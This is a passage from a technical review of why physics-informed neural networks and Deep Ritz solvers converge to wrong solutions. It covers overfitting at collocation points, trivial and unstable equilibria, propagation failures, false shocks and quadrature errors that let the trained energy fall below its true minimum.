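| Wave | 0.81% (10,504) | 0.038% (444) |
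| Allen–Cahn | 5.5% (10,504) | 0.036% (4,396) |

Andersen and Matsubara estimate that the extra derivatives double the computation per training step in theory, though the runs need fewer points and converge faster.

The ordinary penalty on the squared weights also removed the failure on convection, and it did so in 32-bit arithmetic, though it needed more iterations and left a higher test loss. This is the strongest argument against the claim that 64-bit arithmetic is necessary. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights kept the training and test losses together, so the overfitting was gone, but the solution still had a large error. Andersen and Matsubara suspect that this penalty restricts the network too much.

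Andersen and Matsubara read the Allen–Cahn failure, where the two losses stayed close together, as a genuine optimisation problem, and 64-bit arithmetic fixed it, as the precision hypothesis predicts. Late in the 64-bit run, however, the test loss began to rise after the network had learned the solution, and the most accurate result came from combining 64-bit arithmetic with the penalty. The final losses do not reflect this improvement. The penalised network ended with a higher loss than the plain 64-bit network (0.00004 against 0.000013), although its error was about 150 times smaller. The penalty itself may account for the higher loss.

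### Was the failed network close to a global minimum?

Andersen and Matsubara claim that training on convection reaches a "near-global minimum", and they use this to argue against Krishnapriyan and colleagues' explanation that it reaches a local minimum with a high loss. But the training loss in their plot is about 0.1, which is too high to support the claim. (The plot's caption names the wave equation, but the text and the number of points both fit the convection run.) In their own comparison, plain 64-bit PINNs reach a loss of 0.000005 on convection, and the least accurate of the successful methods reaches 0.0009. Those networks used different loss terms and more points, but these differences can't easily explain losses more than 100 times lower.

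A loss of 0.1 doesn't prove overfitting either. Take the function

$$u(x,t) = g(x-50t), \qquad g(y) = \begin{cases}\sin y & 0\le y\le 2\pi,\\ 0 & y<0.\end{cases}$$

It describes a wave that leaves the domain on the right and never comes back in on the left. Any function of $x-50t$ satisfies the convection equation, so the residual is zero everywhere once one rounds off the corner at $y=0$ slightly. The initial profile is right too. Only the boundary condition fails, and only during the first lap, when the wave arrives at the right end while the left end is at zero. The boundary term of the loss is then

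$$\int_0^{2\pi/50}\sin^2(50t)\,dt = \frac{\pi}{50} \approx 0.063.$$

This function is zero on 94% of the domain and has a relative error of 97%, yet its loss is lower than the failed network's. Fresh collocation points would give the same loss of 0.063, so gaps between the points don't explain the low value. If the wave runs for five more laps before it disappears, the solution is far better but the loss is unchanged, because the same mismatch happens later.

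The stability argument for convection required the solution to match exactly at the two ends of the domain, and a soft constraint doesn't ensure that. At a speed of 50, the wave passes the boundary so quickly that the loss barely increases if the wave disappears there. The low training loss alone is therefore compatible with a failure of the continuous loss, with poor optimisation and with overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is the gap between the training and test losses and the dips in the residual. That evidence doesn't depend on calling the result a "near-global minimum".

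Overfitting also doesn't easily explain some of the older results. In their time-marching comparison on convection, Krishnapriyan and colleagues used 10,000 collocation points and a network with fewer than 8,000 parameters. This network had much less freedom to fit the points separately than Andersen and Matsubara's, which had about 50,000 parameters and 800 points, yet the ordinary PINN still had an error of 74% at a speed of 30. Time marching kept the total number of points the same, so with intervals of 0.1 a network of the same size had a tenth as many points to fit at each stage. That should have made overfitting easier, but the errors fell. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a shorter stretch of the solution is also simpler. Premature stopping is a plausible cause of these failures, since the 2021 code uses PyTorch, which defaults to 32-bit arithmetic.

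### Pseudo-time stepping

Wang, Koohy and colleagues (2026), in *When PINNs Go Wrong*, agree with Andersen and Matsubara that optimisation is not the whole problem. They argue that the sampled residual loss is also at fault because it admits trivial and spurious solutions. Their remedy keeps the same equation but changes how training approaches its solution.

Pseudo-time stepping is an old technique from computational fluid dynamics. It adds an artificial time $\tau$ to a problem and lets the solution evolve in $\tau$ until it stops changing. For the convection equation, one would solve

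$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \tau} = -\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + 50\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right).$$

When $u$ no longer changes with $\tau$, the bracketed term is zero and $u$ satisfies the original equation. If the initial condition and the periodic boundary conditions hold exactly, the correct values at $t=0$ spread into the domain as $\tau$ increases. After one unit of $\tau$, they have replaced the entire starting guess, even if that guess was zero.

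Cao and Zhang (2023), in *TSONN*, turned this into a training method for neural networks. In its explicit form, it works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy $u_n$ of the current network and compute its residual $r_n$ at the collocation points.
2. Take one pseudo-time step to get a target at each point, $\bar u = u_n - \Delta\tau\, r_n$.
3. Train the network for $K$ iterations to match these targets, with the usual boundary and initial terms still in the loss. The new term is the mean of $(u_\theta - \bar u)^2/\Delta\tau^2$.
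4. Replace the frozen copy with the new network and repeat.

At the start of each round, $u_\theta$ equals $u_n$, so the new term is the mean squared residual and the loss has the same value as in an ordinary PINN. The gradient is different because the targets are fixed numbers, so training does not differentiate the residual. For the stationary ripple with $k=10$, the residual is 500 times the size of the ripple, so the gradient with respect to the network's output is proportional to 500, compared with 500 squared in an ordinary PINN. The contrast between steep and flat directions is still large, but much smaller.

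An implicit form of the method computes the residual from the network during training instead of from the frozen copy. With a very large $\Delta\tau$ it becomes an ordinary PINN. Cao and Zhang tested it on the flow around a cylinder, using Laplace's equation and a fixed mesh of 200 by 100 points. The ordinary PINN's loss fell within a few hundred iterations and then hardly moved, and the flow near the cylinder was wrong. The implicit method failed in the same way with $\Delta\tau = 100$ but produced the correct flow with $\Delta\tau$ of 10 or less.

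The explicit form converged with $\Delta\tau=100$, although a conventional explicit solver on the same mesh could only use steps of about 0.0001. This worked only while the network matched its targets loosely. In tests with $\Delta\tau=1$, training diverged once $K$ reached 50. Cao and Zhang suggest that networks learn smooth patterns first, so a few iterations filter out the growing errors, but they have no full explanation.

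Pseudo-time stepping alone doesn't help against a function whose residual is zero at every collocation point. For the staircase on the rod, $r_n=0$ at all nine points, so the targets equal the network's current values, the loss is zero, and training stops. Wang and colleagues therefore combine pseudo-time stepping with resampling. Suppose the next batch includes the points 0.05 and 0.15, on either side of the first steep rise. With $A=50\pi$, the curvature is about $+157$ at 0.05 and $-157$ at 0.15, so a pseudo-time step of 0.001 raises the first target by 0.157 and lowers the second by the same amount. Repeated steps flatten the stairs into a slope, and then the heat drains out through the cold end, as in a real rod.

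Fresh points would raise the loss of an ordinary PINN too, and *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes periodic resampling as a form of regularisation in its own right. Pseudo-time stepping also moves the values the way the physical process would, whereas minimising the squared residual allows any change that reduces it, including flattening a wave. Wang and colleagues say the method's main benefit is to reveal and avoid spurious solutions, rather than to ease the optimisation. Cao and Zhang's cylinder result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim, since the method rescued their run even though the mesh never changed. Easier optimisation must explain at least some cases.

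The choice of the step $\Delta\tau$ matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues found that the training loss is not a reliable guide for choosing it. They set it automatically by estimating how strongly the residual at each point responds to a change in the solution and taking the largest stable step. They report better accuracy and robustness across a varied set of equations.

### Matching explanations to equations

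*CI-PINN* (2026) lists long-time prediction, stiff dynamics and sparse collocation points as separate settings in which PINNs can converge to wrong solutions with low residuals. The benchmark results also point to more than one cause. Allen–Cahn is the clearest case of an optimisation failure, and higher precision fixes it. On the wave equation, poor conditioning can stall the optimiser even with plenty of collocation points, and overfitting causes a 64-bit run with 144 points to fail.

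On the reaction equation, the network that Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained was close to zero everywhere. This doesn't look like overfitting, because zero satisfies the equation between the collocation points as well as at them. *Regularizing PINNs against Unstable Fixed Points* (Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory, 2026) points out that a constant solution of this kind is a global minimum of the residual term and can become a local minimum of the full loss. For the initial profile in this benchmark, the zero function has a total loss of about 0.22, compared with 0.00001 for a plain 64-bit network that solves the problem. A user who knew that such a low loss was achievable would not mistake the zero function for a successful solution.

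The cause of failure remains most disputed for convection. Overfitting is a well-supported explanation when a large network is trained on 400 interior points, but a poor explanation when a small network is trained on 10,000. The slow spread of information from the initial condition may contribute to failure in both settings. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) tries to correct this slow spread.

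An experiment that needs fairly little compute could distinguish these explanations. It would continue training a failed 32-bit convection network from the same weights and on the same points, but in 64-bit arithmetic. If the training loss, test loss and solution error all fall, the first run stopped too early. If only the training loss falls, the network is overfitting. If none of the three changes, a local minimum becomes more likely, and the next step is to compute the training loss of a good solution, obtained with a curriculum, at the same points. A much lower loss than the failed network's would confirm that the optimiser had missed a better minimum.

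Building the periodic boundary conditions into the network would also help, because the wave could then not disappear at the boundary. A network that is zero from $t=0.2$ onwards would have to let the dye fade within that time. Even with the best choice of a wrong initial profile, its continuous loss would be at least $0.5/(1+0.2) \approx 0.42$. If its training loss were still 0.1, the remaining loss of at least 0.32 would have to come from errors between the training points.

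## Which wrong solutions does the equation itself allow?

The staircase on the rod violates its equation in every gap between collocation points. Other wrong solutions violate theirs in only one small region, or hardly at all. A network can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still solve a different problem, if it departs from the intended problem where doing so adds little to the loss.

### Trivial solutions

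The zero function's loss of one half in the convection example comes entirely from its mismatch with the initial profile. A network can avoid that loss by starting from the right profile and switching to zero soon afterwards, like the networks that Doumèche and colleagues constructed for the heat equation.

Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, observed this switch on a mass attached to a spring. The mass starts at rest at $-2$ and obeys $1.5\,u'' = -1.5\,u$, so the solution is $u=-2\cos t$. With 68 random collocation points, a PINN reproduced the oscillation accurately. With 32, it usually followed the oscillation for a while, then dropped to zero and stayed there. The equation holds before and after the drop. The residual had a sharp peak during the drop, but the peak fell in a wide gap between two neighbouring collocation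 points, so no point sampled it.

Leiteritz and Pflüger's remedy is to penalise the steepest slope of the squared residual at any collocation point, much like Andersen and Matsubara's later gradient penalty. With it, 32 random points were enough. On a regular grid, 12 points were enough. They also trained 30 networks for each number of points from 10 to 50. At around 20 points, almost all the grid runs succeeded and most of the random ones failed. A regular grid spaces its points evenly, whereas Latin hypercube sampling, the usual random scheme for PINNs, can leave neighbours almost twice as far apart. Leiteritz and Pflüger suspect that regular grids would do poorly in higher dimensions.

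A denser grid helps when the wrong solution depends on a gap between grid points. It helps less when the wrong solution also has a low continuous loss. Liu (2026) examined such a case in *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations*. The shallow-water equations describe the depth and momentum of water in rivers and on flood plains. Liu divides the water into cells, as a conventional finite-volume solver does. The loss compares the change in each cell's water and momentum with what crosses the cell's faces, instead of using the residual at scattered points.

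The test channel is 15 m long and 5 m wide and contains a block. The water starts at rest, 0.4 m deep, and then 0.38 cubic metres per second flow in for 360 seconds. After training on the equations and conditions alone, the network predicted almost still water everywhere except near the inlet. Its velocity error was 0.166 m/s, while the average speed through an unobstructed cross-section would be 0.19 m/s. Its depth error was only 2.5 mm, compared with 4.5 mm for a network that had learned the flow correctly from 200 velocity measurements, so comparing depths alone would have favoured the wrong network.

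Still water of uniform depth is in balance in every cell away from the inlet. The loss averages over all cells, so the imbalance in the few cells near the inlet adds little to it. Checking the total volume would reveal the error immediately, because in 360 seconds about 137 cubic metres of water enter a channel that holds 30.

Liu tested how well the loss separates the two states by multiplying the correctly trained network's momentum by a factor between 0 and 1.5, leaving the depth unchanged.

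| Term of the loss | Zero momentum | Trained solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-volume loss | 0.00391 | 0.00056 | 7 |
| Misfit to the measurements | 0.00636 | 0.0000205 | 310 |

Liu concludes that adding the measurements multiplies the gradient signal towards the right solution by about 44, but that figure comes from dividing 310 by 7, not from measuring a gradient. Gradients depend on differences in the loss, not on ratios. Going from zero to full momentum lowers the finite-volume loss by 0.0034 and the misfit by 0.0063, so with equal weights, adding the measurements would make the average slope about three times as steep. More importantly, the test shows that motionless water has a low finite-volume loss.

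The training runs are better evidence that measurements help. With 50 velocity measurements the error fell from 0.166 to 0.022 m/s, and with 200 it fell to 0.0077. However, training on 200 measurements without the finite-volume loss already gave 0.010, so most of the improvement came from the measurements. Adding the loss reduced the error by a further 23%, which is hard to judge because Liu reports a single result for each set-up. On a one-kilometre reach of the Savannah River, training without data failed again, with a velocity error of 0.60 m/s.

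### When the right solution doesn't spread

*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* offers a general account of how networks end up at trivial solutions. Only the initial and boundary points carry information about which solution is correct, so the correct solution must spread inward from them during training. If the interior settles on a trivial solution first, the two meet at a narrow barrier with a large residual, and the correct solution stops spreading.

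An extreme barrier for the convection equation is

$$u(x,t) = \begin{cases}\sin x\,\left(1-\dfrac{t}{0.01}\right) & 0\le t\le 0.01,\\[4pt] 0 & t>0.01.\end{cases}$$

The initial profile is correct and the values at the two ends match. Until $t=0.01$ the residual is $-100\sin x + 50\,(1-t/0.01)\cos x$, whose mean square is $5000+417$, and afterwards it is zero. The continuous mean squared residual over one time unit is therefore about 54, more than a hundred times the total loss of the zero function. But if all the collocation points come after $t=0.01$, the sampled loss is zero. With 100 uniformly random points, the chance of this is more than one in three.

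A slow fade needs no gap at all. Let the wave travel correctly but weaken steadily until the end of the simulation at time $T$:

$$u = \sin(x-50t)\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{mean squared residual} = \frac{1}{2T^2}.$$

For $T=1$ this is 0.5, the same as for the zero function. For $T=5$ it is 0.02, and extra collocation points don't change it, because the residual is smooth and spread over the whole domain. A gradual departure from the true solution therefore adds little to the loss in a long simulation.

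This fits the experiments in *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Penwarden, Jagtap and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary PINN with 10,000 collocation points consistently solved a convection problem up to $T=1$. With $T=5$ and proportionally more points, the wave gradually faded and the rest of the domain stayed at zero. With $T=1$ and only 2,500 points, the wave stopped abruptly instead. An abrupt end therefore suggests too few points, while a gradual one suggests too long a time span.

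A region of zeros can also mean that training hasn't finished. In one of their runs with $T=1$, the network's output in the later part of the domain was still zero after 2,500 L-BFGS iterations but correct after 10,000. When they divided the time span among several networks and trained them simultaneously, more iterations made little difference. The later networks, which were linked to the initial condition only through their neighbours, settled on zero.

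The R3 paper compares convection at speeds of 10 and 50. The residual loss fell steadily at both speeds, but the solution error fell only at 10. To detect this failure without knowing the solution, the paper tracks how unevenly the residual is distributed, using skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values dominate). Both stayed fairly small at a speed of 10 and rose sharply at 50, where a large residual had built up in a small region close to the initial condition. A bell curve has a skewness and excess kurtosis of zero, while a residual with one fixed value on 1% of the domain and zero elsewhere has a skewness of about 10 and an excess kurtosis of about 95.

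This diagnostic works only if some evaluation points lie in the barrier. A correct solution with a steep front could also have an uneven residual, so a high score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove failure.

R3 sampling uses the same idea to choose training points. It keeps the points with large residuals, resamples the rest from the whole domain, and releases a retained point once training has reduced its residual. Points accumulate at a barrier until the barrier disappears. R3 uses only the residuals of the current points, whereas RAR searches a dense set of perhaps 100,000 to a million candidates.

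Another response is to make training follow the order of time. Causal weighting, which Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris introduced, divides the collocation points into successive times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and multiplies the residual loss at time $t_i$ by

$$w_i = \exp\Big(-\epsilon\sum_{k<i} L_r(t_k)\Big).$$

The sum is the loss at all earlier times. With $\epsilon=1$ and an accumulated earlier loss of 5, the weight is 0.007, so a low residual at later times barely reduces the total loss. Once the earlier loss has fallen to 0.05, the weight is 0.95. Penwarden and colleagues point out that the results are sensitive to $\epsilon$, so users train repeatedly with different values and use computing time on late points that have little effect on the loss. The weights also can't detect a drop between two of the chosen times, because every $L_r(t_k)$ is then zero and every weight is 1.

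Time marching enforces the order more strictly because it adds each interval to the problem only after the earlier ones are finished. It solved the convection problem up to $T=5$. The fade calculation suggests that this worked because fading to zero within an interval of length 0.1 gives a mean squared residual of 50.

### Equilibria that should not last

Zero is one example of a fixed point, a state in which a system remains if nothing disturbs it. A pendulum has two fixed points, hanging straight down and balanced upright. The upright one is unstable, so no real pendulum stays there, but it satisfies the equation of motion exactly. The residual does not depend on whether a fixed point is stable.

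Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, trained 100 networks for each of several starting angles and simulation times on a pendulum without friction, which should swing for ever. They counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 15%. For a network with four layers of 50 neurons and tanh activations, the success rates were:

| Simulated time | Start at 25° | Start at 100° | Start at 175° |
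|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 7.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last case, 61 of the pendulums came to rest hanging down and 39 upright. A larger network did better, with success rates of 49%, 84% and 1% for the longest time. Small swings take about two time units, so even the longest simulation covers fewer than four swings.

For the growth equation $y'=y(1-y^2)$, a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a good approximation to the right one. Nonzero solutions move away from 0 and approach 1 or $-1$. If $y$ starts at 0.01 and the simulation runs to $t=10$, the true solution passes 0.7 at about $t=4.6$ and then approaches 1. A function that stays at 0.01 has the right initial value and a residual of about $-0.01$, so its mean squared residual is about 0.0001. The exact solution has zero loss, but a network only approximates it, and small errors along the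 steep rise can easily raise its loss above 0.0001.

Rohrhofer and colleagues tested this equation with the initial value built into the network. As a control, they used ten labelled points to guide some networks to the true solution, then removed the points and continued training on the residual alone. These networks kept the true solution, which shows that the architecture could represent it. But when the initial value was close enough to 0, the unguided networks reached a lower loss than the guided ones with the wrong solution. Rohrhofer and colleagues conclude that even an optimiser without gradients couldn't find the true solution in such cases. This goes a little too far, because which solution has the lower loss depends on how accurately the network can represent the true one, and a better network or higher precision could reverse the order.

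One remedy penalises unstable equilibria directly. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, compute at each collocation point the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the system's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives with respect to the state. An eigenvalue with a positive real part means that small disturbances grow. For a system $x'=f(x)$, the penalty at a point is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_\theta'\|^2}{\varepsilon}\right)\sum_{\lambda}\max(\operatorname{Re}\lambda,\,0).$$

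The exponential is close to 1 only where the candidate solution is almost stationary, so the penalty has little effect on a trajectory that passes quickly through an unstable region. For $y'=y-y^3$, the only eigenvalue of the Jacobian is $1-3y^2$, which is 1 at the unstable point $y=0$ and $-2$ at the stable points $y=\pm1$. The penalty shrinks to zero by the halfway point of training.

In tests with 20 random starting states, the penalty raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on the van der Pol oscillator and from 30% to 70% on the Duffing oscillator, two standard nonlinear systems. For one starting state of a predator–prey model, it never helped. It would also do nothing for the pendulums that wrongly came to rest hanging down, because the eigenvalues there are purely imaginary and the penalty is zero. In the pendulum experiments, this was the more common failure for the smaller networks.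 Judging the stability of a steady state is much harder for partial differential equations, which Babic and colleagues leave to future work.

### Vortices that never form

When a fluid flows slowly past a cylinder, the wake behind it is steady and symmetric. This wake becomes unstable when the Reynolds number, which measures inertia relative to viscosity, exceeds about 48. The cylinder then sheds vortices alternately from its two sides. The steady flow still satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations and the boundary conditions.

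Chuang and Barba (2023), in *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, first checked their PINN at a Reynolds number of 40, where the wake is steady. Its drag coefficient was 1.60, close to the 1.63 of a conventional solver. At a Reynolds number of 200, the solver began to shed vortices at about $t=75$. The PINN agreed with the solver until then, but its flow stayed steady until the end of the run at $t=200$. Its drag coefficient should have been 1.38 but was 0.95, the same as for a PINN trained on the steady equations.

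This network may have solved its stated problem correctly. The domain, the boundary conditions and the initial flow were all symmetric about the centreline, and a symmetric start leads to a symmetric solution. Conventional solvers usually produce vortex shedding because small numerical errors break the symmetry and the instability amplifies them. An engineer would care about a different problem, though, because real flows always contain disturbances.

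The failure is harder to explain in runs that begin with an asymmetric flow. Chuang and Barba gave another PINN 16 snapshots from the solver, covering about three shedding periods up to $t=140$. Once the data ended, the network produced no new vortices. The existing ones drifted downstream, and the wake went back towards the steady state. Rohrhofer and colleagues found the same at a Reynolds number of 100 with data from the first half period. Their network reached a physics loss of 0.000083 with the wrong, steadying flow. A control network with data for all three periods reproduced the shedding, but its physics loss was higher, at 0.000207. Choosing between the two networks by physics loss would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. The control also had to fit the data, so its loss may not be the lowest possible for the right flow.

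Delcey, Regan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-free continuous-time physics-informed neural networks for vortex shedding*, obtained shedding in a symmetric domain without reference data. They started with fluid moving at speed 1.5 above the centreline and 0.5 below it, then used time marching, with a separate network for each time window of 0.4, about 7% of a shedding period. At a Reynolds number of 100, the shedding frequency and mean drag were within 0.5% of a conventional solver's values.

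An asymmetric start apparently does not always prevent a steady solution. Delcey and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Çıbık in which a single network covered the whole time span and the initial flow was slightly asymmetric. The solution still relaxed to a nearly symmetric, steady wake. The short windows used by Delcey and colleagues may explain the difference, since a network has to depart sharply from the equations to reach the steady flow within 0.4 time units. But their initial asymmetry was also much larger, and they have not yet tested how its size affects the result.

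The frequency and drag agreed with the reference, but the lift force was wrong, with more than half of its variation taking place in sudden jumps between windows. Each network inherited the velocity from the previous one but not the pressure. In an incompressible fluid, no equation gives the pressure's rate of change. The velocity determines the pressure at each instant, through the requirement that the fluid keep its volume. Delcey and colleagues passed on the pressure as well and added the time derivative of this requirement to the loss. The jumps in lift became 20 times smaller, but after $t\approx58$ the mean drag began to drift, rising from 1.51 to about 1.6 within two shedding periods. In the original version, the mean drag from $t=25$ to $t=200$ was 1.500, against a reference value of 1.492.

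### Jumps that create energy

A wrong solution can also violate the equation only at isolated points in space. For the Allen–Cahn equation, Rohrhofer and colleagues consider a function that is 0 for $|x|\le0.5$ and $-1$ elsewhere. Both values are equilibria, so the residual is zero except at the two jumps, and random collocation points have zero probability of landing there. After 50,000 training epochs, one of their networks resembled this function at late times, but after 200,000 it was close to the true solution.

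Diffusion smooths out jumps in the Allen–Cahn equation, so any jump there is wrong. Other equations produce genuine ones. Burgers' equation without viscosity,

$$u_t + \left(\tfrac12u^2\right)_x = 0,$$

is a simple model of shock waves, in which each value of $u$ travels at speed $u$. Derivatives don't exist at a shock, so mathematicians use the weak form. It requires

$$\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(u\,\varphi_t+\tfrac12u^2\,\varphi_x\right)dx\,dt+\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}u(x,0)\,\varphi(x,0)\,dx=0$$

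for every smooth test function $\varphi$ that vanishes far away and at late times.

Now let $u$ start at $-1$ to the left of $x=0$ and at $1$ to the right. A jump that stays at $x=0$ satisfies the weak form exactly. The term with $\varphi_x$ integrates to zero because $\tfrac12u^2=\tfrac12$ on both sides, and the term with $\varphi_t$ cancels the last integral because $u$ doesn't change over time. A spreading fan, in which $u=x/t$ for $|x|\le t$ and $u$ keeps its original values outside, also satisfies the weak form exactly. The fan is the physical solution, meaning the one obtained by solving the equation with a little viscosity and then letting the viscosity go to zero.

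The entropy condition selects the fan. For Burgers' equation it requires, again in the weak sense,

$$\left(\tfrac12u^2\right)_t+\left(\tfrac13u^3\right)_x\le 0,$$

which means that a shock may destroy the energy $\tfrac12u^2$ but not create it. Across the stationary jump, $\tfrac13u^3$ rises from $-\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac13$, so the jump creates energy at a rate of $\tfrac23$ per unit time. If $u$ is 1 on the left and $-1$ on the right, the same calculation gives a loss of $\tfrac23$, and the stationary jump is then a genuine shock.

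An ordinary PINN loss does not distinguish between these two jumps. If the false one is smoothed into $\tanh(x/\varepsilon)$ and the genuine one into $-\tanh(x/\varepsilon)$, the residual in both cases is $uu_x$, and its square integrates over $x$ to $4/(15\varepsilon)$. Sampling more densely near the jump would help remove the false shock, but it would penalise the genuine one equally.

De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro developed weak PINNs (wPINNs) for such equations and, as Liu reports, proved that they approximate the entropy solution. Their loss measures the residual in a dual norm, which is the largest value the residual gives when paired with any test function of a given size, so a genuine shock no longer has a huge loss merely because it is steep. But this norm would also be zero for the false jump if it were applied only to Burgers' equation, so a weak loss must also test the entropy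 condition.

Classical solvers face the same choice. The Roe flux, a standard formula for what crosses a face between two cells, becomes for Burgers' equation

$$F=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12u_L^2+\tfrac12u_R^2\right)-\tfrac12\left|\tfrac{u_L+u_R}{2}\right|(u_R-u_L),$$

where $u_L$ and $u_R$ are the values on either side. For $-1$ and $1$ the last term vanishes and the flux is $\tfrac12$, the same as at every other face. No cell ever changes, and the false jump persists. The usual cure, an entropy fix, adds dissipation where the wave speed changes sign. This lowers the flux at the jump, so the left cell rises, the right cell falls and the fan opens.

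Liu builds an entropy fix into the finite-volume loss. In a one-dimensional dam break, with water 2 m deep on one side and 0.5 m on the other, a network trained on this loss without any data reproduced the spreading wave and the shock with a depth error of about 6 cm. The fix does not prevent the trivial solution in the channel with the block, because still water has no shocks and creates no energy.

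## How can a computed energy fall below the true minimum?

A residual loss is a sum of squares, so a wrong function can reduce it to zero but never below. The Deep Ritz method, which E and Yu proposed in 2018, instead trains a network to minimise an energy. The exact energy integral is lowest at the solution, but the weighted sum that a computer uses in its place may have no lower bound.

### The energy of a heated rod

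Take the rod with one end in an ice bath and the other insulated, and heat it evenly along its length:

$$-u''(x) = 1 \quad (0<x<1), \qquad u(0)=0, \qquad u'(1)=0.$$

The solution is $u = x - x^2/2$, which reaches 0.5 at the insulated end. The Ritz energy of any candidate with $u(0)=0$ is

$$E(u) = \int_0^1\left(\tfrac12 u'(x)^2 - u(x)\right)dx.$$

The insulated end needs no term of its own, because the minimiser satisfies that condition automatically. Integrating by parts gives $\int_0^1 u\,dx = \int_0^1(1-x)\,u'\,dx$, and completing the square then gives

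$$E(u) = \tfrac12\int_0^1\big(u'(x)-(1-x)\big)^2dx \;-\; \tfrac16.$$

The energy is therefore never below $-1/6$, and only the solution, whose slope is $1-x$, reaches that value.

The integral can also be estimated from ten midpoints, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each with weight 0.1. A function that climbs steadily to 10 just before the first point and then stays flat has slope 0 and value 10 at all ten points, so its estimated energy is $-10$. Its true energy is about $+990$, because the climb has a slope of 200 over a length of 0.05 and contributes 1,000. For a step of height $H$, the estimate is $-H$ while the true energy is roughly $10H^2 - H$. The estimate falls without limit as $H$ grows, so the sampled energy has no minimum.

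The lower bound on the exact energy depends on integration by parts, which relates the values of $u$ to its slopes. The sampled sum loses this bound because a flexible network can take almost any combination of values and slopes at the ten sample points. The sum is lowest when the slopes are zero and the values are very large.

The staircase on the unheated rod used the same gaps, but there the true solution still had the lowest possible score. Taylor and Pardo (2025), in *Stochastic Quadrature Rules for Solving PDEs using Neural Networks*, compare this to the interpolation property in optimisation theory, where a single function minimises every term of the sum at once. The exact solution minimises every term of a residual loss, wherever the points are, but not every term of an energy. A network that already represents the heated rod's solution perfectly can lower its score by 0.01 by adding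 a step of height 0.01 before the first point, so training can move away from the right answer after finding it.

### Trained networks below the floor

Gradient descent finds these steps in practice. Rivera, Taylor and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons and 31 weights on two one-dimensional problems with known solutions, $x^{0.7}$ and $x^2$, for $0<x<10$ (*On quadrature rules for solving Partial Differential Equations using Neural Networks*, 2021). They divided the interval into four elements for the first problem and ten for the second, with a three-point Gauss rule in each element. This rule is exact for polynomials up to degree five, but not generally for neural networks. In both runs the training loss fell below its value for the exact solution, and the networks' solutions were badly wrong. Their slopes were almost zero at the quadrature points of the first element, as in the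 ten-point example.

Those networks had more weights than quadrature points, but the problem can also occur when points far outnumber parameters. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *A Shallow Ritz Method for Elliptic Problems with Singular Sources*, trained a network with 151 parameters on 1,920 fixed points. Their equation has a source concentrated on a circle inside a square. After about 25,000 iterations, the training loss dropped well below the theoretical minimum. When they recomputed the energy from a million test points, it stayed above the minimum throughout and started to rise at about the same iteration. The terms for the boundary and the circle were accurate, so the error came from the integral over the square, which contains the squared gradient.

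Counting parameters gives little protection, because a single sigmoid neuron can form a step between two points, however many points there are.

Taylor and Pardo's example has 20 midpoints and a network with 1,951 parameters. After 4,000 iterations, the solution jumped between quadrature points, especially near the first two, and the loss was far below the true minimum.

Courte and Zeinhofer (2021), in *Robin Pre-Training for the Deep Ritz Method*, warn that the sampled energy has no lower bound on a sufficiently expressive set of functions, but show that this hardly mattered in their experiments. They solved Poisson's equation, the higher-dimensional version of the rod problem, on a disk, a ring and a square. During training, they compared the loss on the fixed grid with an estimate from a million random points. The two differed by about 0.0001 on the disk, 0.001 on the ring and up to 0.1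 on the square, which is around 1% of the square's true minimum of about $-9.9$. On the disk, they saw no steady growth of the gap late in training.

Their grids were much finer than Lai and colleagues'. The disk had about 90,000 interior points for a network with 687 parameters, and neighbouring points were 0.006 apart instead of 0.05. Only a much steeper step would have fit between the points. The runs also stopped at 10,000 iterations, whereas Lai and colleagues' loss fell below the true minimum at around 25,000, so the experiments don't show that these grids would prevent the problem in longer runs.

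### Restoring the floor

Lai and colleagues solved their problem by drawing 1,600 new random points at every iteration, which kept the training loss close to the true energy. In the ten-point example, uniformly random points all miss the climb about 60% of the time, giving a score of $-10$. Otherwise, at least one point lands on the climb, and the score is nearly 2,000 or more. The average over many draws is the true energy of 990, so training eventually removes the step, even though the step lowers the score in most individual batches.

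Taylor and Pardo find that this kind of noise limits how quickly training converges. Accurately integrating the *gradient* that the optimiser uses matters most, since an accurate loss doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. They reduce the noise with integration rules that place random points in each mesh cell and are exact for low-degree polynomials.

They also warn that random points are not enough if the rule is biased, meaning its average over many draws differs from the true integral. Suppose a rule shifts each of the ten midpoints by a random distance of at most 0.02. No point lands below 0.03, so the rule misses any step that finishes before then, however long training lasts. A finer grid narrows this gap but doesn't remove it.

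One remedy that Rivera and colleagues propose is adaptive integration, which keeps the points fixed between checks. Each check compares the estimate for each element with the sum of the estimates for its two halves, and splits the element if they disagree. In the ten-point example, the first cell contributes $-1$ as a whole but about 999 as two halves, so the method would find the step immediately. Another remedy adds an upper bound on the quadrature error to the loss. If the bound holds for every network of the chosen design, the new loss can't be lower than the network's true energy, so it can't fall below the true minimum. The bound is hard to derive, and Rivera and colleagues do so for a network with one hidden layer in one dimension.

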